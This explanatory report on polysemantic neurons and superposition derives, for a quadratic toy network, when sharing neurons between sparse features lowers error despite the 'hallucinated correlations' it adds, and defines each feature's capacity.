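# Why a small network spreads features across shared neurons: true correlations, hallucinated correlations and polysemantic neurons

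## Features, neurons and the choice a small network faces

Many neurons in trained neural networks respond to several unrelated things. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's internal parts to work out what it computes, call these neurons polysemantic. Such neurons make that work harder. Olah and colleagues (2020) note in *Zoom In* that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, there are in effect 25 connections, which nobody can examine one at a time.

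One explanation for polysemantic neurons is that the input has more useful properties than the network has neurons. The network may fit its training data better if properties share neurons than if it ignores the ones left over. But sharing also makes the output depend on products of unrelated properties, a dependence that is absent from the data. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) called these false dependences "hallucinated correlations" and worked out, for one small model, exactly when the benefit of sharing outweighs the harm they do.

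### Neurons, features and directions

A neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Scherlis and colleagues instead square the sum in their model, because squares make the algebra tractable.

A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, such as a dog's snout in a picture or the name of a month in a sentence. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three and commits only loosely to one. Small models avoid this problem because the experimenter builds the input from separate numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and counts each number as one feature.

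The weights from features to neurons form a matrix $W$ with a row for each neuron and a column for each feature. Column $i$, written $w_i$, is called the feature direction and gives how strongly feature $i$ feeds each neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$ and $w_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The first neuron then receives $x_1 + 0.6x_3$ and the second receives $x_2 + 0.8x_3$.

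A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Both neurons in the example are polysemantic. A well-known case from a real network is neuron 4e:55 of the image classifier InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. *Zoom In* argues that the neuron responds to these as separate features rather than to some subtle visual property that cats and cars share, because synthetic images that excite it contain distinct cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

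Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting feature directions overlap. A layer with two neurons has two dimensions, which allow only two perpendicular directions, so the third feature in the example has to overlap with at least one of the others. This overlap causes interference. Reading feature 1 along its own direction gives $x_1 + 0.6x_3$ instead of $x_1$ alone.

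Overlap alone is a weak requirement, since any set of random directions would meet it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requires that some decoder, a rule for getting the features back out of the layer, recover each feature to within a stated error. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same definition and gives a simple example. Two independent features each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the layer stores only their difference, $h = x_1 - x_2$. If $h$ is 1, only the first feature is on, and if $h$ is −1, only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel and $h$ is 0, just as it is when both are off.

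At $p = 0.1$ that collision happens on 1% of inputs, and a ReLU decoder accounts for about 89% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder accounts for 50% at any value of $p$. So one dimension can hold two usable features if they are rarely on together and the decoder is nonlinear.

Superposition is a property of feature directions and polysemanticity is a property of neurons, so neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes produces polysemantic neurons, even though the directions still don't overlap.

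### Dropping features or sharing neurons

Storing two numbers and reading them back is a matter of compression. Scherlis and colleagues looked at a network that has to compute something from its features. The target $y$ is a weighted sum of their squares,

$$y = v_1x_1^2 + v_2x_2^2 + \dots,$$

where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Each neuron squares the weighted sum that it receives, and the network adds up the results together with a constant. With one neuron for every feature the task is trivial, since each neuron can square its own feature.

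Now take two features of importance 1 and a single neuron. If the neuron receives only $x_1$, the output is $x_1^2$ and the network has dropped the second feature. If it receives $x_1 + x_2$, the output is

$$(x_1 + x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 2x_1x_2.$$

Both squares are now present. So is the cross-term $2x_1x_2$, which the target does not contain.

The cross-term between two features is zero only when their directions are perpendicular, and a layer of $D$ neurons can have at most $D$ mutually perpendicular directions. A network with more features than neurons must therefore either give some features zero weight or have nonzero cross-terms. It can also do both, for example by giving one feature its own neuron, spreading several others across shared neurons and giving the rest zero weight.

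The network "chooses" an arrangement only figuratively. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average squared error, so the question is which arrangement has the lower error.

### Two senses of "correlation"

The literature uses the word "correlation" for two different relations, and the central claim makes little sense to a reader who mixes them up.

The correlation in "hallucinated correlation" is between an output and some function of the inputs. Despite the name, the derivation uses covariances throughout, which measure how far two quantities move together. In the data, $y$ rises and falls with $x_i^2$, a true correlation that gets stronger as the importance $v_i$ grows. The product $x_1x_2$ has zero covariance with $y$, because the features are independent and have mean zero. But the shared neuron's output does covary with $x_1x_2$, since the product is one of its terms. This is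 the hallucinated correlation, because it is present in the model's output and absent from the target.

The other sense concerns two input features that tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues give the example of "December" and "Christmas", which turn up in the same passages of text. Elhage and colleagues imagine an image classifier in which fur, ears and eyes occur together. The quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues assumes independent features, so it contains no correlation of this kind. A hallucinated correlation is therefore not a mistaken estimate that two features go together. It is also unrelated to the invented facts in chatbots' answers that people call hallucinations.

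The two senses overlap when features are not independent. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were usually nonzero together and had the same sign, their product would be large on many of the inputs where the target is large, so a cross-term would reflect a real correlation. It is safe to call every cross-term a hallucination only if the features are assumed to be independent.

### Sparsity and kurtosis

Whether a network benefits from sharing neurons between features depends heavily on how often those features are nonzero at the same time. A feature is sparse if the probability $p$ that it is nonzero is small. Most candidate features of real data look sparse. For example, few sentences mention any given month, and few pictures contain a dog.

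The algebra of the quadratic model contains a related quantity, the kurtosis. For a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the mean of the fourth power, $k = \mathbb{E}[x^4]$. The fourth power magnifies large values and shrinks small ones toward zero, so $k$ is high when a variable is usually near zero but occasionally takes an extreme value. A normal variable has a kurtosis of 3.

The simplest sparse feature makes the link explicit. Let $x$ equal $+\sqrt{1/p}$ or $-\sqrt{1/p}$, with equal chances for the two signs, on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and let it equal 0 on the rest. The signs balance, so the mean is 0. The square of $x$ is $1/p$ whenever $x$ is nonzero, which gives a variance of

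$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] = p \cdot \frac{1}{p} = 1.$$

The fourth power is $1/p^2$ whenever $x$ is nonzero, and so

$$k = \mathbb{E}[x^4] = p \cdot \frac{1}{p^2} = \frac{1}{p}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the feature takes the values ±3.16 on a tenth of inputs and has a kurtosis of 10. With $p = 0.01$, the kurtosis is 100. A feature that is always +1 or −1 has $p = 1$ and a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible, and at $p = 1/3$ the kurtosis is 3, the same as a normal variable's. The nonzero values grow in magnitude as the feature becomes rarer because the variance has to stay at 1. Without that rescaling, a rarer feature would contribute less to the target, and it would be hard to separate the effect of sparsity from that of importance.

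Sparsity makes it rare for the two features sharing the single neuron to be nonzero together. At $p = 0.1$, both are zero on 81% of inputs, exactly one is nonzero on 18%, and both are nonzero on 1%. The shared neuron is exactly right when at most one feature is nonzero, which is 99% of inputs. On the remaining 1%, the target is 20 and the output is 40 or 0, depending on whether the signs agree, so the error is 20. A neuron that drops the second feature misses a contribution of 10 on the 10% of inputs where that feature is nonzero.

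Compared with dropping a feature, sharing doubles the size of the mistake but makes it a tenth as frequent. Doubling a mistake quadruples its square, so sharing has a lower average squared error. If each feature were nonzero half the time, sharing would still double the mistake but would only halve its frequency, and dropping a feature would be better.

A feature's kurtosis depends on more than its sparsity. Scherlis and colleagues show that a sparse feature's kurtosis is the kurtosis of its nonzero values divided by $p$. If those values are spread evenly over an interval centered on zero, the feature's kurtosis is $1.8/p$, or 18 at $p = 0.1$, compared with 10 for the two-valued feature. A variable can also have high kurtosis without being sparse. The Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, has a kurtosis of 6, but a variable that follows it is practically never exactly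 zero. In the quadratic model, the average error depends on the features' distribution only through $k$, so sparsity matters there because it raises the kurtosis.

The association between sparsity and kurtosis is older than this literature. In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, Field (1994) treated high kurtosis as the signature of a sparse code and measured it for codes of 55 natural scenes. Kurtosis was highest when the codes' bandwidths were similar to those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex.

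### Where the idea came from and what can test it

In March 2020, *Zoom In* used the word "superposition" for an oddity in InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron that detects cars and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. The essay suggested that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, produced superposition on purpose in small networks and described it as a balance between the benefit of representing a feature and the interference it causes. In a paper released in October 2022 and revised as late as March 2025, Scherlis and colleagues, mainly from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replaced the earlier paper's compression task with the sum of squares and stated the tradeoff between true and hallucinated correlations.

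This derivation shows which weights have the lowest error when the features are independent and the neurons square their inputs. It does not show whether training arrives at those weights. Scherlis and colleagues expect that, more generally, the tradeoff "often" arises when a model cannot represent the exact correlations in its data, but the derivation does not prove this.

Researchers can train small networks on synthetic data to check whether the predicted arrangements appear, and whether they still appear when ReLUs replace squares. The experimenter makes the features, so it is clear which ones a neuron responds to. But the experimenter also decides how the features behave, and usually makes them independent. Prieto and colleagues loosen that restriction by training a network to compress and reconstruct a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Each word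 is a known feature, and the way words occur together comes from real writing. Reconstructing the list is still much simpler than predicting text.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where a polysemantic neuron lowers the error without any superposition, so finding a polysemantic neuron is not enough to show that feature directions overlap.

Interpretability researchers most want to understand trained language models, but nobody knows those models' features in advance, so researchers have to estimate them from the network's activity. Shi and colleagues sort claims about such estimates into six levels. The lowest level requires a decoder that predicts the feature from the activity better than a guess made without the activity. A stronger claim requires an intervention that changes the feature and thereby changes the network's behaviour along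 the claimed pathway. The highest level requires an account that predicts internal and outward behaviour it was not fitted to. Finding that a language model's neuron responds to unrelated kinds of text is evidence near the bottom of this scale. The finding is compatible with the tradeoff, but it doesn't measure the error that sharing prevents or the cross-terms that sharing adds.

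## How the error splits into true and hallucinated correlations

With two features and one neuron, we can compare sharing with dropping by listing the possible inputs, but the list soon becomes unmanageable as we add features. Scherlis and colleagues instead use a formula for the average squared error with any number of features and neurons. The formula depends only on the importances, the kurtosis, and the lengths and overlaps of the feature directions.

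### The target and the output as matrices

Now let there be $N$ features and $D$ neurons. The features are still independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and all have the same kurtosis $k$. No importance $v_i$ in the target $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$ is negative. With $b$ for the constant, the network's output is

$$\tilde y = \sum_a \Big(\sum_i W_{ai}x_i\Big)^2 + b.$$

Multiplying out the square for neuron $a$ gives each product $x_ix_j$ the coefficient $W_{ai}W_{aj}$. Summed over the neurons, these coefficients make the dot product $w_i \cdot w_j$ of the two feature directions, so

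$$\tilde y = \sum_i |w_i|^2 x_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_i x_j + b.$$

The sum over $i \neq j$ runs over ordered pairs, so the pair of features 1 and 2 appears twice, which gives the 2 in a cross-term like $2x_1x_2$.

A quadratic form is a weighted sum of squares and pairwise products, and its coefficients form a symmetric matrix. The output's matrix is $W^TW$, with the squared lengths $|w_i|^2$ on its diagonal and the dot products elsewhere. The target's matrix has the importances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The output equals the target on every input only if the two matrices are equal.

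With too few neurons, $W^TW$ can't equal the target's matrix. The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent columns, and $W^TW$ has rank at most $D$. If all $N$ importances are positive, the target's matrix has rank $N$, which is larger than $D$.

The output depends on the weights only through $W^TW$, so rotating all the feature directions together does not change the output. *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik, 2019) proves that, for continuously distributed inputs, two such networks of the same size (without the constant) compute the same function only if a rotation or reflection turns one set of weights into the other. An error formula for this model can therefore show how much feature directions overlap, but not how they line up with individual neurons. If two directions overlap, however, at least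 one neuron must respond to both features, since otherwise every term of their dot product would be zero.

### Deriving the average error

On a single input, the error is

$$\tilde y - y = \sum_i a_i x_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}(w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_ix_j + b, \qquad a_i = |w_i|^2 - v_i.$$

Each pair now appears once, with the factor 2 written out. The number $a_i$ is how much the network over- or underweights the square of feature $i$.

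Every $x_i^2$ has mean 1. Subtracting that mean from each square and collecting the leftover constants gives

$$\tilde y - y = \sum_i a_i (x_i^2 - 1) + 2\sum_{i<j}(w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_ix_j + \Big(b + \sum_i a_i\Big).$$

Apart from the constant in the last bracket, every term now has mean zero. Any two different terms also have zero covariance. For $x_1^2 - 1$ and $x_2^2 - 1$, this is because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent. The product of $x_1^2 - 1$ and $x_1x_2$ is linear in $x_2$, so its average has a factor $\mathbb{E}[x_2] = 0$. The product of $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_3$ is $x_1^2x_2x_3$, and its average is zero for the same reason.

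Squaring the whole sum and averaging therefore leaves only the average square of each term. The variance of $x_i^2$ is $\mathbb{E}[x_i^4] - 1 = k - 1$, and the variance of $x_ix_j$ is $\mathbb{E}[x_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2] = 1$. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\tilde y - y)^2] = \Big(b + \sum_i a_i\Big)^2 + (k-1)\sum_i a_i^2 + 4\sum_{i<j}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2.$$

The constant $b$ appears only in the bracket, and the best choice is $b = -\sum_i a_i$, which makes the bracket zero. This choice gives the output the same mean as the target. What remains is the expected loss,

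$$L = (k-1)\sum_i \big(|w_i|^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2.$$

The 4 has become a 2 because the sum has gone back to ordered pairs.

Scherlis and colleagues derive this formula by expanding a sum over four indices. In three intermediate lines of their appendix, the term in $b$ mistakenly has the squared diagonal entries $a_i^2$ instead of $a_i$, but their final formula is correct.

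Gamarnik and colleagues had already derived an equivalent formula in 2019, while studying whether gradient descent can recover the weights of a network that generated the training data. Let $A$ be the difference between the target's matrix and the network's. For features of variance 1, their formula is

$$L = \Big(\sum_i A_{ii}\Big)^2 + 2\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2 + (k-3)\sum_i A_{ii}^2.$$

A squared diagonal entry has a total weight of $2 + (k-3) = k-1$, and a squared off-diagonal entry has weight 2, as before. Their network has no constant $b$ to remove the squared sum of the diagonal entries, so that term remains.

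### Which part is hallucinated

The covariances of the target and the output show what the two sums measure. The covariances with the square of a feature are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y, x_i^2) = (k-1)\,v_i, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\tilde y, x_i^2) = (k-1)\,|w_i|^2.$$

The covariances with the product of two different features are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y, x_ix_j) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\tilde y, x_ix_j) = 2\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

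The network reproduces the true correlation with $x_i^2$ exactly when $|w_i|^2 = v_i$. It has a hallucinated correlation with $x_ix_j$ whenever the two directions are not perpendicular. Substituting the covariances into the loss makes the split explicit:

$$L = \sum_i \frac{\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde y, x_i^2) - \mathrm{Cov}(y, x_i^2)\big]^2}{k-1} + \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(\tilde y, x_ix_j)^2.$$

Each term is the squared difference between a covariance in the output and the same covariance in the data, divided by the variance of the square or product involved. For a product, the covariance in the data is zero and the variance is 1, so the term is just the squared covariance in the output. This rearrangement requires $k > 1$.

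The loss is the sum of two parts. The true part is the error from reproducing real correlations with the wrong strength, and the hallucinated part is the error from producing correlations that the data do not contain. A hallucinated correlation can be positive or negative, but the loss depends only on its square.

Only a network with enough neurons can make both parts of the error zero. In a narrower one, lengthening the feature directions to match the importances also increases the dot products between any directions that overlap. Dropping features removes the hallucinated part but leaves an error of $(k-1)v_i^2$ for each dropped feature.

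### How rarity changes the balance

Sparsity affects the two parts differently. The two-valued feature from earlier is nonzero with probability $p$ and has kurtosis $1/p$, so its square has variance 9 at $p = 0.1$ and 99 at $p = 0.01$. The product of two such features has variance 1 in both cases, because the increase in its size exactly offsets the drop in how often it is nonzero. The product is ±10 on 1% of inputs at $p = 0.1$ and ±100 on 0.01% of inputs at $p = 0.01$.

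Dropping a feature of importance 1 therefore adds 9 to the error at $p = 0.1$ and 99 at $p = 0.01$, while a given overlap between two directions adds the same amount at either value of $p$.

This effect occurs even without the rescaling to variance 1. If the nonzero values stay at ±1, the variance of the square is $p(1-p)$ and the variance of the product is $p^2$. Both shrink as the features become rarer, but the product's variance shrinks faster, and the ratio of the square's variance to the product's is still $(1-p)/p = k-1$.

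At $p = 0.1$, the formula also gives the same error as the earlier count for one shared neuron. Two features with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ have no true part and a hallucinated part of $2 \times 2 \times 1^2 = 4$. The error from dropping one feature is 9 by the formula and 10 by the count, because the count left out the constant.

At the other extreme, a feature that is always +1 or −1 has $k = 1$. Its square is always 1, so the target is a constant. The network can match it by setting all its weights to zero and using only $b$, and any overlap only adds error.

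### Fitting a matrix of limited rank

Minimizing this loss means finding the matrix of rank at most $D$ closest to the target's diagonal matrix, weighting errors on and off the diagonal differently. This is a weighted form of low-rank approximation, a standard problem in data compression.

At $k = 3$ the weights are equal, since $k - 1 = 2$, and the loss is twice the sum of squared differences between the two matrices. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest rank-$D$ matrix to a diagonal matrix with no negative entries keeps the $D$ largest entries and replaces the others with zero. In the network, the $D$ most important features get perpendicular directions and the rest get no weight. If the importances tie at the cutoff, other arrangements do equally well, and some of them involve sharing.

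The normal distribution has $k = 3$. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) studies training in this case. The inputs are normally distributed, and the target is a weighted sum of their squared components along perpendicular directions. The network subtracts each neuron's mean output, which serves the same purpose as $b$, and the average loss is a fixed multiple of the squared distance between two matrices.

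The analysis assumes gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps and unlimited data, and importances that fall off as a power of their rank. In the limit of many input dimensions, the network learns the directions one after another, starting with the most important, each in a time inversely proportional to its importance. With importances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the second direction takes twice as long as the first and the third three times as long. A narrow network learns about as many directions as it has neurons. With these importances and a very long list of directions, the resulting formula implies that ten neurons leave about 6% of the target's variance unexplained. So at $k = 3$, under these conditions, training does reach the arrangement that drops the least important features.

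Below $k = 3$ the same arrangement is still the best one. To see why, write $\|A\|^2$ for the sum of all squared entries of $A$ and rearrange the loss as

$$L = (k-1)\,\|A\|^2 + (3-k)\sum_{i \neq j}A_{ij}^2.$$

When $k$ is between 1 and 3, neither part can be negative. Keeping the $D$ most important features makes the first part as small as the rank allows and the second part zero, so no other arrangement has a lower loss. This holds whether or not the features are equally important.

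When $k > 3$, the coefficient $3-k$ is negative, so the proof fails. Errors on the diagonal then have the larger weight, so a network can reduce its loss by accepting some overlap to match the squares better. Weighted low-rank approximation has no general closed-form solution, but this case has only two weights and a diagonal target. Scherlis and colleagues solve it for unequal importances too.

Sharing neurons can reduce the loss only so far. Gamarnik and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss of any network whose weight matrix has too low a rank. For the target here and $k$ of at least 3, the bound is $2v_{\min}^2$, where $v_{\min}$ is the smallest importance. It also holds with the constant $b$, because $b$ removes only a part of the loss that is not used to derive the bound. If every feature has importance 1, a network with too few neurons therefore has a loss of at least 2 however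 rare the features become, while the loss from dropping a feature grows without limit.

Gamarnik and colleagues also show that any full-rank stationary point, where the gradient of the loss is zero, has the lowest possible loss. This result doesn't apply to narrow networks, because their weight matrices never have full rank.

### Three features and two neurons

The smallest case in which every neuron is shared and the directions can still spread out evenly has two neurons and three features of importance 1. The numbers here are calculated from the formula of Scherlis and colleagues. In this example, $k = 10$, which corresponds to two-valued features that are nonzero on a tenth of inputs.

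If two features get a neuron each and the third gets no weight, the output is $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 1$. It has no cross-terms, but the coefficient of $x_3^2$ is off by 1, so the loss is $9 \times 1^2 = 9$.

The alternative is to point the three directions 120° apart in the plane. Give each one a squared length $n$. The cosine of 120° is −1/2, so every pair has a dot product of $-n/2$. The true part of the loss has three terms and the hallucinated part has six ordered pairs:

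$$L = 9 \times 3\,(n-1)^2 + 2 \times 6 \times \frac{n^2}{4} = 27(n-1)^2 + 3n^2.$$

At $n = 1$ the network reproduces all three squares at full strength and the loss is 3, all of it from hallucinated correlations. The loss is lowest at $n = 0.9$, where its derivative $54(n-1) + 6n$ is zero. There the true part of the loss is 0.27 and the hallucinated part is 2.43, for a total of 2.70, which is less than a third of the loss from dropping a feature.

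One set of weights that does this is approximately

$$w_1 = (0.949,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.474,\ 0.822), \qquad w_3 = (-0.474,\ -0.822).$$

The first neuron receives $0.949x_1 - 0.474x_2 - 0.474x_3$ and the second receives $0.822(x_2 - x_3)$. After both have squared their inputs, the network's output is

$$\tilde y = 0.9\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 - x_1x_2 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3) + 0.3.$$

Each active two-valued feature has a square of 10, so it adds 10 to the target. The following table covers every case, where the error is the output minus the target.

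| Active features | Share of inputs | Target | Output | Error | Contribution to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0.066 |
| One | 24.3% | 10 | 9.3 | −0.7 | 0.119 |
| Two, same sign | 1.35% | 20 | 9.3 | −10.7 | 1.546 |
| Two, opposite signs | 1.35% | 20 | 27.3 | +7.3 | 0.719 |
| Three, all the same sign | 0.025% | 30 | 0.3 | −29.7 | 0.221 |
| Three, one sign different | 0.075% | 30 | 36.3 | +6.3 | 0.030 |

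The contributions add up to 2.70, apart from rounding. On 97.2% of inputs, at most one feature is active and the error is no larger than 0.7. Most of the loss comes from the 2.7% of inputs with two active features. When two features are active with the same sign, the output is 9.3, the same as for one active feature.

The network that drops the third feature has an error of +1 on 90% of inputs and −9 on the other 10%, so it never makes an error as large as 29.7. Sharing has a lower average squared error here, but its worst errors are larger. A loss that penalized rare large errors more heavily than squaring does could make dropping the feature the better choice.

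The target has a variance of $3 \times 9 = 27$, so sharing leaves 10% of it unexplained and dropping leaves 33%.

A compromise would give one feature its own neuron and let the other two share the second neuron. With the best weights, the loss is about 3.27, which is much better than dropping a feature but worse than spreading all three evenly over both neurons.

### Any number of equally important features

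The same calculation works for $N$ features of importance 1 and $D$ neurons. Let $r = N/D$ be the number of features per neuron, and suppose again that every direction has squared length $n$.

The main step is to find the smallest possible total overlap. The eigenvalues of $W^TW$ add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is $Nn$, and at most $D$ of them are nonzero. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of all squared entries of the matrix. For a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when the $D$ eigenvalues are equal, so each is $Nn/D = rn$ and the squares add up to

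$$D\,(rn)^2 = N r n^2.$$

The diagonal entries account for $Nn^2$ of this, which leaves $N(r-1)n^2$ for the overlaps. Scherlis and colleagues prove that directions with this property exist for any $N \ge D$. The three directions at 120° are an example.

The loss is therefore

$$L = N\big[(k-1)(n-1)^2 + 2(r-1)n^2\big],$$

and the best squared length is

$$n = \frac{k-1}{2r+k-3}.$$

Substituting this value gives the loss with sharing. The loss without sharing comes from dropping $N - D$ features at a cost of $k-1$ each:

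$$L_{\text{share}} = \frac{2N(k-1)(r-1)}{2r+k-3}, \qquad L_{\text{drop}} = \frac{N(k-1)(r-1)}{r}.$$

Dividing one by the other leaves

$$\frac{L_{\text{share}}}{L_{\text{drop}}} = \frac{2r}{2r+k-3}.$$

This ratio, like the three-feature example, is calculated from the formula of Scherlis and colleagues. With more features than neurons, it is below 1 exactly when $k$ is greater than 3. The number of features per neuron changes how much sharing helps, but not the threshold. In the example, $r = 1.5$ and $k = 10$, so the ratio is $3/10$, which matches the losses of 2.70 and 9.

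Above the threshold, spreading equally important features evenly is the best arrangement, even when their directions can have unequal lengths. By the eigenvalue argument, if direction $i$ has squared length $n_i$, the loss is at least $(k-3)\sum_i n_i^2$ plus terms that depend only on the total of the $n_i$. When $k$ is above 3, the sum of squares for a given total is smallest if all the lengths are equal.

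The table gives the loss with sharing as a fraction of the loss without it.

| Features per neuron | k = 6 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

For two-valued features, substituting $k = 1/p$ turns the ratio into $2m/(2m + 1 - 3p)$, where $m = rp$ is the average number of active features per neuron. When features are rare, this is close to $2m/(2m+1)$. If one feature is active for every ten neurons, sharing removes more than four-fifths of the loss that dropping would leave. If ten features are active for every neuron, it removes only about a twentieth. The benefit of sharing therefore depends much more on how many features are active per neuron on a typical input than on how many features the layer represents in total.

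The makeup of the remaining error also changes. At the best length, the ratio of true to hallucinated error is $2(r-1)$ to $k-1$. In the three-feature example that is 1 to 9, so nearly all the error is hallucinated. With ten features per neuron and $k = 10$, it is 2 to 1. Overlap then adds so much error that the best squared length is only 1/3. The network still represents every feature, but it reproduces each true correlation at a third of its strength, and this accounts for most of its error.

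### What the formula assumes

The derivation relies on the features being independent, which makes the covariances between different terms vanish and fixes the variance of every product at 1. Uncorrelated features do not guarantee this. Suppose a pair of two-valued features are always active on the same inputs but have independent signs. They are uncorrelated, and their product is still uncorrelated with the target, but its variance is $k$ instead of 1. At $p = 0.1$, the same hallucinated correlation would add ten times as much error. Other kinds of dependence can put real cross-terms into the target, and an overlap may then fit a true correlation.

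The features must also have mean zero. Many natural features don't, because they are sometimes present and never negative. If two independent features each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the target $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has a covariance of $2p^2(1-p)$ with $x_1x_2$, because the product is nonzero only when both squares are. This covariance is small for rare features, but the cross-term is no longer purely hallucinated.

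The assumption of a common kurtosis matters less. If each feature has its own kurtosis $k_i$, the same derivation weights its squared diagonal error by $k_i - 1$ and still weights the overlaps by 2.

The model cannot represent negative importances, because its neurons only add squares and $|w_i|^2$ is therefore never below zero. The best it can do with a feature whose $v_i$ is negative is give it no weight. A network that could subtract some neurons' squares would have other options. Ben Arous and colleagues also consider only positive importances and neurons that only add.

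The network also has just one output, so cross-terms from different neurons can cancel before the loss is computed. In the three-feature example, the first neuron contributes $+0.45x_2x_3$ and the second contributes $-1.35x_2x_3$, but the loss depends only on their sum, $-0.9x_2x_3$. The compression task of Elhage and colleagues has a separate output for each feature and sums their squared errors, so the same feature directions can have a different loss there.

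The threshold at $k = 3$ depends on the neurons being quadratic. The error of a quadratic network contains only squares and pairwise products of features, so the average squared error involves no moment above the fourth. With ReLU neurons, the average error can depend on the whole distribution of the features, and kurtosis alone no longer determines when sharing has the lower loss.

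## Which features share neurons, and how widely each is spread

When all features are equally important and the kurtosis is above 3, the best arrangement spreads them evenly over the neurons. When importance varies, the best arrangement can also be a mixture, in which some features have a dimension to themselves, others share dimensions and the rest are not represented. To find the best mixture, Scherlis and colleagues work out how to divide the layer's $D$ dimensions among the features.

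### Capacity as a share of a dimension

The capacity of feature $i$ is

$$C_i = \frac{|w_i|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself, so the denominator is the numerator plus the squared overlaps with other features. Capacity is 1 if $w_i$ is perpendicular to every other direction, and it falls toward 0 as the overlaps grow. The formula is undefined for a dropped feature, where $w_i = 0$, and Scherlis and colleagues set its capacity to 0.

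Reading the layer along $w_i$ gives the sum of $(w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_j$ over all features. The features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the variance of this readout is the denominator of $C_i$. The numerator is the part of that variance that comes from $x_i$, so capacity is the share of the readout's variance due to feature $i$, and the rest is interference from the other features.

The first example in this report's introduction to superposition has three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Reading along the third direction gives $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 + x_3$, whose variance is $0.36 + 0.64 + 1 = 2$. Feature 3 contributes 1 of this, so its capacity is 0.5. The other two features have capacities of 0.74 and 0.61, for a total of 1.85. If the three directions are instead equally long and 120° apart, each feature has a capacity of $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 2/3$,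 and the total is exactly 2, the number of neurons.

Elhage and colleagues had introduced the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality" and observed that it adds up to the number of dimensions when features are packed efficiently. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total can never be higher:

$$\sum_i C_i \le D.$$

Their proof uses the columns of $W^TW$. Column $i$ lists the dot products of $w_i$ with every feature direction, so its $i$-th entry is $|w_i|^2$ and its squared length is the denominator of $C_i$. $C_i$ is therefore the squared cosine of the angle between column $i$ and the coordinate axis for feature $i$. Since $W^TW$ has rank at most $D$, its columns span a space of at most $D$ dimensions. The vector in that space closest in angle to an axis is the axis's projection, so $C_i$ is at most $P_{ii}$, the squared length of that projection. The squared lengths for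 all $N$ axes add up to the dimension of the space, so the $C_i$ add up to at most $D$.

### What more capacity is worth

Write $n_i$ for the squared length $|w_i|^2$. The definition of capacity then gives the total squared overlap of feature $i$ with the other features as $n_i^2(1/C_i - 1)$, and the loss becomes

$$L = (k-1)\sum_i (n_i - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_i n_i^2\Big(\frac{1}{C_i} - 1\Big).$$

The true part is unchanged. The hallucinated part now has one term per feature instead of one per pair of features. Features still compete, but only through the budget and the requirement that some set of weights has the chosen capacities and lengths.

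The marginal value of capacity is the rate at which the loss falls as a feature gains capacity:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = \frac{2n_i^2}{C_i^2}.$$

It is never negative, so the best arrangement uses the whole budget and the capacities add up to $D$.

The length $n_i$ can also change when a feature gains capacity. For a given capacity, the loss is lowest at

$$n_i = \frac{(k-1)\,v_i\,C_i}{2 + (k-3)\,C_i},$$

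and with this length the marginal value is

$$2\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{2 + (k-3)\,C_i}\right)^2.$$

Capacity now appears only in the denominator, multiplied by $k-3$. As the feature gains capacity, its marginal value therefore falls if $k$ is above 3 (diminishing returns), rises if $k$ is below 3 (increasing returns), and stays constant if $k$ is exactly 3.

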